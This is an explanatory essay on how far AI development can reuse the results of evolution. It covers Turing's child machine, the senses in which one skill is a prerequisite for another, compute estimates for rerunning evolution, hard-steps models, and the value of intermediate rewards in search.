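# Reusing the results of evolution to speed up the search for intelligent behaviour: what can be skipped and what cannot

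## The claim that evolution's work can be reused, and the reply

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing proposed building a thinking machine without writing out everything an adult knows. Engineers would build a "child machine", a program simple enough to write but able to learn, and then educate it. Turing compared the search for a good child machine with evolution, and he expected the engineers to be faster. Evolution found intelligent behaviour through a very long process of trial and error, and engineers can study and copy its results. Turing's comparison raises the still-disputed question of how much of that process engineers can skip and how much any attempt has to repeat.

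### Turing's child machine

Turing came to the idea partly through arithmetic. He guessed that a program able to pass for a person in typed conversation would need about a billion binary digits of storage, and he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. Sixty programmers working at that rate would need fifty years if they threw nothing away, so he wanted a faster method.

On his account, an adult mind comes from its state at birth, its education and its other experience. If the state at birth is simple, engineers can write that part and let teaching supply the rest. He pictured the newborn brain as a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". If a newborn's brain instead holds a lot of mechanism, most of the work is in finding the child machine, which is the part that took evolution so long.

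Turing did not expect the first child machine to be any good. The experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, then try another. He compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to the machine as mutations, and the experimenter's judgment as natural selection.

He gave two reasons for expecting this loop to beat evolution. First, survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure advantages. An animal has to live and breed before its number of descendants means anything, and bad luck kills many well-made animals. An intelligent experimenter can devise a quicker test. Second, the experimenter need not rely on random changes, and after tracing a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change that would remove it.

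### Search and training

In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing had already described evolution as a search for a combination of genes, with survival value as the criterion, and suggested that intellectual activity consists mainly of various kinds of search. Bull notes in *Using genetical and cultural search to design unorganised machines* that Turing also thought mechanisms modelled on social learning might prove useful. This report uses "search" in a similarly broad sense, to mean any process that tries candidates and keeps the better ones. Fitness is the score used to judge which ones are better.

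Suppose a woman who has never baked wants to make good bread. She varies the flour, water and waiting time, tastes each loaf, and keeps the recipe for the one that tastes best. The recipes are the candidates in her search, and the taste of the bread is their fitness. In nature, the candidates are organisms, and their fitness is their success in leaving descendants.

Training a neural network is also a search in this sense. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, and training changes them a little at a time to improve the score. Usually a calculation gives the direction in which to move each number. In that respect, training looks more like the work of Turing's experimenter, who has some idea what to alter, than like random mutation.

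Developers train networks in several ways, and the baker could use any of them. In reinforcement learning, she bakes, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever came before a good score. Turing described this rule for his child machine, using reward and punishment signals, though he thought rewards alone carry too little information to teach much. A reward is sparse if it comes only when the whole task succeeds, such as a prize for her loaf at the village show. Credit for getting the dough to rise would be an intermediate reward. A teacher who starts her on flatbread and works up to sourdough is using a curriculum, a sequence of tasks from easier to harder.

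In imitation learning, she watches a skilled baker and copies the movements, without needing to taste anything. Pretraining has no close human equivalent. She would go through a library of cookbooks, letters and chemistry texts, guessing each word before uncovering it and adjusting after each check, until she guessed well. She would then have learned much of what people have written about bread without having touched any dough. Developers start training today's language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, with this kind of pretraining, mostly on human text, and then add imitation and reinforcement learning.

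### What evolution left behind

An engineer might reuse at least four kinds of material. Genomes hold the heritable changes that survived, but a genome guides an animal's growth inside a living cell, and nobody can simply read off from it how the grown brain computes. Nervous systems are the grown machinery itself, but to copy one, an engineer would have to measure it finely enough and know which details matter. Animal behaviour is easier to collect, since a camera can record a squirrel's jump without harming the squirrel, but the film doesn't show how the squirrel controls the movement. Human culture, especially written text, comes closest to a form that a machine can take in directly. People wrote much of it to pass on what they knew, and they often included their reasoning along with the result.

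Survivors carry a record of what worked, but most of evolution's failures left no record. Turing touched on this when he asked whether a learning machine should try possibilities in order or at random. His example was finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. (The answer is 81.) Someone who works upwards from 51 never tries the same number twice, while someone who picks at random may. Turing thought that evolution has to work in the random way because there is no way to keep track of the genetic combinations already tried.

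Some failures do leave evidence. Where a stretch of DNA has stayed nearly the same across distant species, biologists infer that most changes to it did harm. People also record some of their own failures, such as lost chess games and unsuccessful experiments. But an engineer who hopes to avoid evolution's mistakes mostly has no list of them to consult, so it is more useful to have a starting point that already avoids them.

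### Four shortcuts

A shortcut is anything that lets a search reach a result in fewer trials than the process that first found it. Four different things fit this definition, and each needs different evidence.

An engineer can avoid retrying known failures. Turing's puzzle gives a rough idea of how much this helps. There are 149 numbers between 50 and 200. Someone who draws them at random, with repeats, needs 149 draws on average to find the one that works, while someone who never repeats a draw needs 75. A perfect memory therefore only about halves the work. Genomes have vastly more possible combinations, so crossing off single failures would hardly reduce the total. The saving becomes large only when one failure rules out many candidates at once. For example, a baker who learns that boiling water kills yeast can drop every recipe that mixes the two. Turing's experimenter seeks this larger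 saving by looking for the cause of a weakness.

The other advantage Turing describes is judging candidates faster. The baker can check how far the dough has risen and throw out a bad batch before she heats the oven. But a quick test may measure something slightly different from what she wants, since dough that rises fast can make bland bread. Survival is a slow test, but it accounts for everything that affects an animal's descendants.

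Copying a finished design is different again. A sourdough starter, the live culture of yeast and bacteria used to make the bread, takes days or weeks to establish, but a baker can get one from a neighbour and use it without knowing any microbiology. She still has to keep it in conditions where it will live. A copied genome is even more limited, because it does nothing without a cell.

The remaining shortcut is to learn from records of behaviour, such as a film of a baker at work or a shelf of cookbooks. This doesn't require access to the mechanism that produced the behaviour. But the records cover only what someone did and someone thought worth recording, and some things, such as how properly kneaded dough feels, are hard to learn from a book.

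Only copying and learning from records directly use what evolution produced. Faster judging and a memory for failures speed up a fresh search. Evidence for one shortcut is not necessarily evidence for another. For example, a very fast simulator would not show that anyone can copy a brain.

### The reply

The opposing view is that even a search running a million times faster than evolution would still have to develop sight, movement and the ability to handle objects before reasoning and speech, because the later abilities depend on the earlier ones. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued along these lines, citing the large share of evolutionary time that went into perception and movement.

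The difficulty is in "rest on". People who call an earlier skill a prerequisite may mean any of three things.

They may mean that it is a component, an earlier skill that the later one uses. One can test this by removing the earlier skill from someone who has both and seeing whether the later one fails.

They may instead mean that the earlier skill is a stepping stone, which a given search method needs in order to find the later skill, whether or not the later skill uses it. Researchers can test this by withholding the earlier skill from the start, keeping the training method the same, and seeing whether the learner still acquires the later one. Removing the earlier skill afterwards would not test it.

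Or the earlier skill may be only a predecessor, meaning that it came first in history. People baked flatbread long before raised loaves, but that doesn't mean bakers today have to start with flatbread.

### Crawling, walking and cycling

Most people who learn to crawl, walk and cycle learn them in that order, but human infants can evidently learn to walk without crawling first. The *WHO Motor Development Study* (2006) followed 816 children in Ghana, India, Norway, Oman and the United States. About 90% of them reached five of the six movement milestones in a common sequence, but 4.3% showed no hands-and-knees crawling. Adolph, Hoch and Cole (2018), in *Development (of Walking)*, point out that infants in some cultures skip crawling or start it after they can walk. Scientific American's *Crawling May Be Unnecessary for Normal Child Development* gives the example of the Au of Papua New Guinea,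 whose babies, according to the anthropologist David Tracer, spend their time in somebody's arms until they can walk.

Crawling does not look like a component of walking either. In *Learning to Move*, Adolph (2008) describes experiments in which researchers placed infants at the top of an adjustable slope. Experienced crawlers who had just begun to walk refused to crawl down a risky 36-degree slope, but when placed upright moments later, they tried to walk down it. What they had learned about slopes as crawlers did not carry over to walking, and learning took just as long in the new posture.

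Some evidence does suggest that crawling matters. According to *Stimulating the motor development of very premature infants*, the nerves and muscles that organise crawling also seem to underlie walking, so practice at crawling may help. *Potential environmental factors influencing the occurrence of bottom shuffling in ordinary infants* cites recent studies in which crawling experience affected motor development. I don't think either point shows that crawling is required.

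Practice can help without being necessary, and when two skills rely on the same mechanism, that mechanism is the component. Walking certainly has components, since a child needs the strength to hold up her own weight and the balance to stay upright, however she acquired them. Training also matters, and Adolph, Hoch and Cole cite randomised experiments in which a few minutes of daily practice at upright stepping or posture led infants to walk earlier.

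Parkinson's disease provides something close to the removal test for walking and cycling. Some people with the disease have freezing of gait, in which they intend to walk but cannot move forward. *Cycling for Freezing of Gait* (Snijders and Bloem, 2010) describes a 58-year-old man, also discussed in *BrainCycles*, who could take only a few steps, and only with a visual cue. He rode a bicycle with no apparent trouble, but froze again as soon as he got off. *Brain Dynamics Underlying Preserved Cycling Ability in Patients With Parkinson's Disease* (Licen, Rakusa and colleagues, 2022) concludes from later studies that most patients keep the ability to cycle, whether or not they have freezing of gait.

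So people do not seem to use their ability to walk when they cycle, even though walking and cycling use many of the same muscles. The stepping-stone question is whether a child who had never walked could learn to cycle. That needs a different kind of evidence, because these patients had walked for decades before they fell ill.

Balance is another matter. Mercê, Catela and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Cycle*, taught about fifty children aged three to seven who could not yet ride. One group spent six sessions on balance bikes, which have no pedals, so that the child pushes along with her feet and learns to stay upright. The other group spent six sessions on bicycles with training wheels, which let a child pedal without having to balance. Both groups then had four sessions on ordinary bicycles. Every child in the balance-bike group learned to ride, against 77% of the training-wheel group,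 and the balance-bike children needed fewer sessions. (The paper's head counts disagree by one child, which makes no difference to the comparison.)

Riding an ordinary bicycle requires balance, so the children who had put off learning to balance still had to learn it. The balance bike was optional, since most of the other group managed without one. Mercê and colleagues describe an earlier survey that found 29 different sequences of learning bicycles among people who could ride, so the route to balance varied a good deal even though every rider needed it.

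### How far the reply holds

The reply is strong for components. If reasoning uses some earlier skill as a working part, then any finished system that reasons must contain that skill or something that does the same job. But its builders don't have to search for that part again if they can copy it from a system that already has it.

Whether a stepping stone is necessary depends on the search method. A baker whose only feedback is the prize at the village show may never make a good sourdough unless she masters plain loaves first, but if she can copy a skilled baker, she might start with sourdough. A claim that some stage is unavoidable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of search, because imitation learning may be able to skip a stage that natural selection could not.

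The reply fails for abilities that merely came before others. Knowing when two abilities evolved tells us which came first, but not, by itself, whether the later one depended on the earlier one.

Turing also argued against the need for a full set of earlier abilities. His child machine would have no legs and possibly no eyes, but he thought this need not matter much, because Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, had been educated through the communication that remained open to her. Her case is good evidence that a human can learn without sight and hearing, but weaker evidence about machines, because she could touch and move, and she had a brain that evolution had shaped in animals that could see and hear. The children on slopes and bicycles had inherited such brains too, so their experience separates the three senses of "prerequisite" but does not show how much the inheritance contributed.

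The argument about language models involves the same uncertainty. The computer scientist Richard Sutton treats animal-like learning from experience as the foundation of intelligence, while the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy treats pretraining on text as a crude substitute for evolution. Perception and movement evolved before language. Experiments on learners that lack them could test whether language needs them as components or whether natural selection only needed them to reach language.

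## Estimates from the length and scale of evolution

### Brooks's argument from time

Brooks set out his argument around 1990, when most AI researchers wrote programs that manipulated symbols and left sight and movement for later. He wanted to begin with robots that could move around an ordinary room, and he cited the timing of evolution in support. Animals that could sense their surroundings and move through them took most of the history of life to evolve. Reasoning, language and expert knowledge came very late and took very little time. Brooks concluded that sensing and movement are the hard part, and that the later abilities must be fairly simple once those two exist.

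Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, dates the earliest fossils to 3.8 billion years ago, the Cambrian explosion (a burst of new animal forms) to 580 million, the first primates to 55 to 85 million, and humans to about one million. On those dates, humans have existed for less than 0.03% of the history of life.

But evolution spent much of the earlier time on things other than sensing and movement. Neurons appeared less than a billion years ago, when roughly three quarters of life's history was already over. Bacteria respond to their surroundings and many swim, but much of what evolved in that period was the chemistry and structure of cells, which a robot with a battery and a camera does not need. Counting only from the first neurons weakens Brooks's argument, but only slightly, because humans still arrive in the last tenth of one per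 cent of that time.

How quickly reasoning evolved depends on the starting point. Language took very little time if measured from the first humans, but about 500 million years if measured from the first animals that could see, swim and hunt. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, sees no fundamental reason why a species capable of technology could not have arisen at any point in those 500 million years. If sensing and movement make reasoning simple, it is odd that animals had both for so long before any of them developed technology.

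### From time to difficulty

Even if the dates did favour Brooks, it would be risky to infer how hard something is from how long evolution took to produce it.

Evolution was not directed at intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that a better brain may use more energy or take longer to mature, and that where most animals die young, they have little time to benefit from learning. If evolution went for long periods without favouring intelligence, the length of those periods doesn't show how hard intelligence is to produce.

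Some of the delay also had nothing to do with brains. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, attribute much of it to the environment, particularly the slow rise of oxygen, which engineers don't have to wait for. The atmosphere held almost no oxygen until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, about halfway through the Earth's history, and the level settled near today's only 420 to 400 million years ago. The highest permanent settlements suggest that people need at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen. On these figures, the air has been fit for humans for only about the last 9% of the Earth's history, so humans could not have survived a billion years ago, however easy human intelligence is to evolve.

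A skill that evolved late may also have evolved quickly because it reuses existing components. A baker who already has good dough can make raisin bread with a minute's extra work, but that minute doesn't include the work of making the dough. This is close to what Brooks meant. The retrospective *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes a rough model of evolution in which "things get built up and accreted over time". Brooks concluded that reasoning is simple once the rest exists. This leaves open whether an engineer has to produce the rest the way evolution did, and whether reasoning uses all of it.

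### The cost of running evolution again

Shulman and Bostrom tried to express the scale of evolution as a computing requirement that an engineer could plan for, rather than as elapsed time. They asked how fast a computer would have to be to rerun the evolution of nervous systems in one year.

The obvious thing to count is organisms, but they counted neurons. In an artificial version of evolution, most of the computing usually goes into testing the candidates, and testing a candidate for intelligence plausibly means simulating its brain as it develops, learns and thinks. Bacteria, of which there are some 4 to 6 × 10³⁰ alive today, have no neurons and so drop out. (10³⁰ is a one followed by thirty zeros, and each extra zero is one order of magnitude.)

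Insects dominate the neuron count. Shulman and Bostrom took a figure of 10¹⁹ insects alive at once and gave each a fruit fly's 10⁵ neurons, for a total of 10²⁴. This is generous, because many small insects have only a few thousand neurons. They then multiplied by ten to allow for birds, reptiles, mammals, small crustaceans and other animals, which brought the total to 10²⁵. Humans add very little, since before farming there were fewer than ten million people, with fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons between them.

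Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year means running a billion times faster than real time. At that speed, simulating 10²⁵ neurons takes as much computing as simulating 10³⁴ in real time. The number of FLOPS (arithmetic operations per second) needed to simulate one neuron depends heavily on how much detail the simulation includes. Multiplying that number by 10³⁴ gives the following estimates.

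| Model of the neuron | FLOPS per neuron | FLOPS for the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ |
| Electrically realistic neuron | 1.2 million | about 10⁴⁰ |
| Neuron divided into many compartments | about 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | about 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ |

The published range is 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS. The upper figure matches the stated inputs, but those inputs seem to give about 10³⁴ for the lower one, a thousand times more than the published figure. The published 10³¹ looks like a mistake, because it would require assuming that a neuron takes only a thousandth of an operation per second, and the paper gives no reason for a number that low.

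The slip weakens the apparent support for Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that a century of progress would not close the gap. The fastest computer when they wrote, the Japanese K computer, managed 10¹⁶ FLOPS, and they estimated that ordinary computers took about 6.7 years to become ten times more powerful. A century at that rate adds about fifteen orders of magnitude, which would bring a machine like the K computer almost exactly to 10³¹. Their conclusion is clearly true if the lower end is 10³⁴, unless computers improve faster than they assumed, but it is only barely true if the lower end is 10³¹, because a few extra machines would then close the gap.

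### The evolution anchor

Developers usually describe training in total operations (FLOP) rather than operations per second. Over a year (about 3 × 10⁷ seconds), the published range comes to roughly 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP, and the recalculated lower end is 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP.

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a draft report from the funder Open Philanthropy, uses a similar number. TAI stands for transformative AI, software that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. To estimate when the computing needed to train such a system would become affordable, Cotra compared the requirement with six biological quantities, or "anchors". One is the total computation done by all animals with neurons, from the first one to humans.

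*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) estimates how much computation animals have done since neurons appeared about 10¹⁶ seconds ago. It assumes that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any moment and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm, at 10⁴ FLOP per second. Multiplying these three numbers gives 10⁴¹ FLOP.

This nearly matches the recalculated lower end of Shulman and Bostrom's range. The remaining factor of three comes from rounding a billion years, about 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds, to 10¹⁶. Both estimates use a total of 10²⁵ operations per second, Cotra's from worms and Shulman and Bostrom's from 10²⁵ neurons at one operation per second each. The agreement is some reassurance about the arithmetic but only weak confirmation of the estimates, because both rest on guesses about how many small animals there were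 and how much computing their neurons did. A more detailed model of a neuron would add as many as ten orders of magnitude.

Cotra used the evolution anchor as a soft upper bound, reasoning that human designers should be at least as efficient as natural selection. It received 10% of the weight in the forecast. The anchors based on existing neural networks had medians between about 10³¹ and 10³⁸ FLOP.

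Real training runs are far smaller. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, estimated that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers have probably carried out larger runs since then, though they often don't publish the figures. Reaching 10⁴¹ FLOP would take about 200 trillion runs the size of Grok 4's.

This gap is good evidence that nobody needs to repeat evolution's neural computation to get a useful amount of intelligent behaviour. It is not evidence that a search from scratch would take little computation, because developers trained these models on human writing, which is itself a product of evolution and human culture.

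Ahuja and Schmidt also collected criticisms of the anchor, and the proposed corrections differ enormously. One criticism is that the count leaves out the environment in which the animals lived. Nuño Sempere estimated that simulating an environment would take too little computation to change the total. Another critic estimated that simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule would take 10⁶⁰ FLOP. Ege Erdil assumed that all the sunlight reaching the Earth powered computation at the best efficiency physics allows, and got 10⁴⁵ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced that ideal efficiency with the efficiency of a human brain or a human body, which lowered the figure to 6 × 10⁴⁰ or 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP.

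Those last two figures are meant to be upper bounds on everything the planet could have computed, yet they are lower than Cotra's estimate for neurons alone by a factor of two to five. The bounds and the estimate cannot both be right. A gap of that size is small for this literature, but it gives some idea of how uncertain the numbers are.

### Waste that an engineer could avoid

Nobody would rerun evolution exactly as it happened. Shulman and Bostrom list several kinds of waste that an engineer could avoid:

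- Natural selection keeps producing mutations that have reliably been lethal, and makes no use of the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects.
- Much of it acts on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as defences in the endless contest between immune systems and parasites.
- A population can get stuck at a local optimum, a design that every small change makes worse even though a much better design exists further away. An engineer can notice this and move the search elsewhere, or set a curriculum of intelligence tests.
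- Cells needed a whole chemistry for handling energy, whereas computers run on mains electricity.

The estimate already includes some of these savings. It counts neurons over the last billion years, which leaves out the earlier evolution of cell chemistry, so an engineer can't subtract that again. It also leaves out nearly all the waste from mutations that kill an embryo before it grows a brain, because such embryos add almost nothing to a count of working neurons.

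Testing candidates faster could save more computation. An engineer may be able to test a candidate's competence in far fewer operations than its brain would perform over a natural lifetime. The test could also take place in a simple artificial world, such as a game or a set of mathematical problems. Shulman and Bostrom think the best environment is unlikely to be the one that imitates nature most closely, though a sceptic might argue that general intelligence needs something close to the real environment, which evolution did not have to simulate. Shulman and Bostrom also considered letting physical robots evolve in the real world, but that might take millions of years because the robots could not run faster than real time.

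They admit that they have no good way to add all this up. For all they know, the saving could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

That uncertainty matters more than any other in the calculation. If the saving is five orders of magnitude, even the version that needs the least compute takes about 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP, six billion times the estimate for Grok 4. With ten orders it takes 3 × 10³¹, or about 60,000 times the estimate. With 25 orders, the version that needs the most compute takes 3 × 10²⁶, which is less than the estimate for Grok 4. The version that needs the least would then take the K computer about three seconds, which is hard to believe, so the largest saving probably doesn't go together with the neurons that need the least compute. Still, someone could reasonably conclude from these numbers either that artificial evolution is hopeless or that it is within reach.

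None of these savings comes from copying a brain or learning from human records, so the estimate is of little use for judging how much either would save.

### The observation selection effect

Even the upper bound assumes that a second Earth would have a reasonable chance of producing intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom's main point is that the fact that intelligence evolved on our Earth does not show this.

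They compare a case where most planets with life eventually produce something as intelligent as humans with a case where only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. In both cases, anyone able to wonder about this lives on a planet where it happened, however improbable it was. This is called an observation selection effect.

Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar in the slides. Bats and dolphins have sonar, but people could have existed and written papers about evolution on a planet without it. We would therefore not expect to find sonar here if it were extremely hard to evolve, but we would find intelligence here however hard it was to evolve.

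The effect changes the estimate of how much compute is needed. If intelligence arises on one planet in a million, a search that reliably produces it would need about a million Earths' worth of trials, which would raise the estimate from 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁷ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt report a correction from Erdil of up to this size. On the extreme hypothesis, no conceivable computer could run the search.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this situation, and their approaches give different answers. According to the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of some set of observers. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that you should favour hypotheses on which more observers like you exist.

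Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. Heads creates ten people in numbered rooms, and tails creates a thousand. You then learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. If you use only self-sampling, you start with heads and tails equally likely. You were certain to be in one of those rooms under heads but had a 1% chance under tails, so heads is now a hundred times more likely. If you add self-indication, you start with tails a hundred times more likely, because it creates a hundred times as many people. Learning about your room cancels this out, and the odds are even.

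The Self-Indication Assumption favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because the universe would then be full of observers. It favours this view so strongly that almost no biological evidence could change your mind. It also makes you certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like you, provided you gave that idea any initial probability. Anyone who finds that hard to accept has to use the Self-Sampling Assumption instead. We can then infer very little from our own existence about how easily intelligence evolves, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere in the history of life.

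### Octopuses and crows

Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently evolve similar abilities, provides some of that evidence. The existence of humans guarantees that our ancestors evolved intelligence, but not that octopuses did too.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, good memories, visual signals and tool use. The line that led to crows split from ours about 300 million years ago. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools.

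So it can't have been extremely unlikely for evolution to get from an early nervous system to learning, memory and simple tool use. Shulman and Bostrom see limits to this argument. All these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and the evolution of neurons may have been the unlikely step. The ancestor may also have had some obscure feature that made its nervous system unusually easy to extend. Eyes, for example, evolved many times, but always using light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. And an octopus brain may work in a way that could never evolve into anything like a human brain, much as a chess program can play superbly but can't be turned into a general reasoner.

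Crows, elephants and octopuses all sense and move very well, which Brooks thought made the rest of intelligence simple, yet none is known to have anything that matches human language. One possible explanation is that the first species to develop technology prevents others from following. Humans have driven many species to extinction and now occupy the niche that another tool-using species might have taken. Mills and colleagues add that human-like intelligence may have evolved more than once among our close relatives, before our own species was the only one left. This could explain why there is only one such species today, but not why agile animals existed for hundreds of millions of years before the first one appeared.

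### Hard steps

The timing of human evolution is also evidence of how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that the time humans took to appear is within a factor of about two of the time the Earth will stay habitable. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than that, most observers would find themselves on younger planets. If it usually took about that long, the timescales of evolution and of stars would have to match by coincidence. Carter thought it more likely that intelligence normally takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable. Intelligence would then evolve on very few planets, and mostly late in the time they stay habitable.

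Carter attributed the difficulty of evolving intelligent observers to a small number of hard steps. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), he defines a hard step as one that is essential to their evolution and "against the odds within the allowed time".

Suppose *n* hard steps have to happen in order, and each has a small constant chance of happening in any given year. The chance that all of them have happened by time *t* grows roughly as *t* to the power *n*, so with several steps, success tends to come late. On planets where all the steps happen, they tend to be evenly spaced, and the last one arrives on average after a fraction *n*/(*n* + 1) of the habitable period. Carter first assumed that the Earth would be habitable for 10 billion years. Humans appeared after about 4.5 billion, which fits one step. Later research cut the estimate of the habitable period to between five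 and six billion years. On that estimate, humans arrived about 80% of the way through, and the best fit is four steps.

There could be more than four hard steps, but not many more. The economist Robin Hanson calculated that with seven hard steps, only 21% of planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as the Earth did.

Hanson also has an analogy that bears directly on Brooks. A person has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. With no time limit, the locks would take on average about half a minute, six minutes, one hour, ten hours and a hundred hours. Nearly everyone runs out of time, and we only hear from those who succeed. In one of Hanson's successful runs, the three slowest locks took 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. Those times don't show which lock was the hundred-hour one, and a lock that took a million years on average would look the same.

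If intelligence was a lucky result, we can infer almost nothing about how hard a stage was from the time evolution spent on it, as long as the stage was hard at all. A quick final step to language could have been easy, as Brooks thought, or extremely improbable and quick only because little time was left. The model partly supports Brooks, because it makes it very likely that at most one hard step has occurred in the six million years since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees. A long string of lucky accidents between apes and people is therefore unlikely, but the model puts no limit on how hard the one step could be.

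Mills and colleagues question whether there were any hard steps. They consider the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells with a nucleus, multicellular animals, and *Homo sapiens*. They concede that the spacing of these steps, which averages 0.84 billion years, appears consistent with hard steps. But the main reason for thinking the steps improbable is that each seems to have happened only once, and they offer other explanations for that.

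An evolutionary step that seems to have happened only once may have had earlier examples that died out and left no trace. Plants and algae can photosynthesise because bacteria moved into an ancestor's cells more than a billion years ago. Biologists long thought this had happened only once, until they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had acquired photosynthesis in a very similar way about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If those three had lived and died out a billion years earlier, nobody would know that it had happened twice.

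The first success may also block later ones, by taking up the available space or by changing the environment. For example, life probably began when the air had no oxygen, and then released oxygen into it. Mills and colleagues think the steps may have come late because conditions didn't allow them earlier. They offer this as a testable alternative to Carter's argument and don't claim to have refuted it.

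Watson defends the hard-steps model but accepts that the environment caused long delays, so his revised version adds periods in which the next step cannot happen. With *n* hard steps, delays totalling Δ and a habitable period of *T*, the last step arrives on average at (*nT* + Δ)/(*n* + 1). If Δ is 1.5 billion years and *T* is 5.7 billion, the best fit falls from four steps to between two and three. One of these is the appearance of humans, and Watson's candidates for the others are oxygen-producing photosynthesis and complex cells.

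Telescopes may eventually help to settle whether evolution has hard steps. If it has none, most planets with life that last long enough should develop oxygen-rich air. Watson expects that we will almost certainly find no such planets. A detection would count heavily against his view, especially if the air also contained methane, because oxygen on its own can have non-living causes.

The disagreement matters less to someone building an intelligent machine than it might seem, because most of the proposed hard steps concern cells and their chemistry, which an engineer with computers can skip. The exception is the last step, which Brooks expected to be simple.

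### What the totals can limit

The estimates are most useful as rough bounds. If intelligence was not a fluke, and if simulating bodies and surroundings would add only modestly to the computation, then blindly repeating the evolution of nervous systems would take between about 10⁴¹ and 10⁵² FLOP. Any method that uses the results of evolution, or searches more cleverly, should need less. *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends Cotra's method as a way to set such bounds, while agreeing with most of the specific criticisms.

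A bound of this sort cannot show which stages a search needs, because it adds all the neurons together. Leaving out every neuron that insects ever used for flying would lower the total, but it would not show whether a search that skipped flying animals could still reach language.

A list of evolution's hard steps doesn't show which ones a search for intelligent behaviour can skip. Photosynthesis may have been improbable and essential to human evolution, but a computer doesn't need it. We can't tell from the dates of evolutionary events or the total scale of evolution whether a computer needs sight or hands to behave intelligently.

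## Mathematical results on search with and without intermediate rewards

In a mathematical problem, we can keep the target of a search the same, change the feedback and count how many trials the search then needs. We can't do this with evolution on Earth, which ran only once and can't be rerun.

### Twenty switches

Suppose a box has 20 switches, each either up or down, and a lamp that lights only when all 20 are in the right position. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 settings, so someone who guesses at random needs about a million guesses on average.

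A counter now replaces the lamp and shows how many switches are right. She tests any setting, then flips the first switch. If the count goes up, she leaves the switch there, and if it goes down, she flips it back. She does the same with the others and finishes after at most 21 tests. If someone tells her the right setting, she needs no tests.

In an intermediate case, the counter shows only how many groups have every switch right. She can try the settings of one group until the count rises, then move on to the next. With groups of *g* switches, she needs at most 1 + (20/*g*)(2^*g* − 1) tests.

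| Credit for each correct | Most tests needed |
|---|---|
| switch | 21 |
| group of 4 | 76 |
| group of 5 | 125 |
| group of 10 | 2,047 |
| set of all 20 | 1,048,576 |

Even a single intermediate reward, for getting half the switches right, removes more than 99% of the work.

Intermediate rewards save far more guesses on longer problems. Wilf and Ewens (2010), in *There's plenty of time for evolution*, consider someone who guesses every letter of a hidden word at once, learns which letters are right, and then guesses only the rest again. The average number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the word's length. A word of 20,000 letters from an alphabet of 40 takes about 390 rounds on average, although the number of possible words has some 32,000 digits.

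Suppose someone resets the box to a new random target. The copied answer is now no better than any other guess. If she has only the lamp, she faces a million guesses again, but with the counter she can repeat her step-by-step method and finish in 21 tests.

But a copied answer is still useful if the target has changed only a little. If she knows that exactly two switches have changed, she has only 190 pairs to try, even with the lamp.

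Intermediate rewards can also mislead. If the correct setting is all up but the counter shows how many switches are down, the step-by-step method ends as far from the answer as possible. Natural selection has the same limitation. In *Evolution*, a commentary on the digital organisms of Lenski and colleagues, Barton and Zuidema (2003) describe selection as efficient if a series of variants, each fitter than the last, leads to the complex feature. They add that we can't use the standard theory of how gene frequencies change to determine whether such a series exists.

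### How much a reward can teach

Turing observed that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments given.

The answer to a yes-or-no question carries at most one bit of information. Specifying the correct setting of 20 switches takes 20 bits, so no method is guaranteed to identify it from fewer than 20 answers. The step-by-step method comes close to this limit because each flip settles one switch.

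The lamp also gives a yes-or-no answer, but the answer is nearly always no. A failed guess rules out only one setting in a million. On average, the first guess yields about 0.00002 bits, so a sparse reward can provide far less information than Turing's limit allows.

Turing gave the example of a child learning the poem "Casabianca" by a game of Twenty Questions, with a blow for every "no", who would be very sore by the end. He therefore wanted other, "unemotional" channels of communication. A teacher could use rewards and punishments to train a machine to obey orders in some symbolic language, and then use orders to convey the rest. For the box, the teacher would read out the 20 positions.

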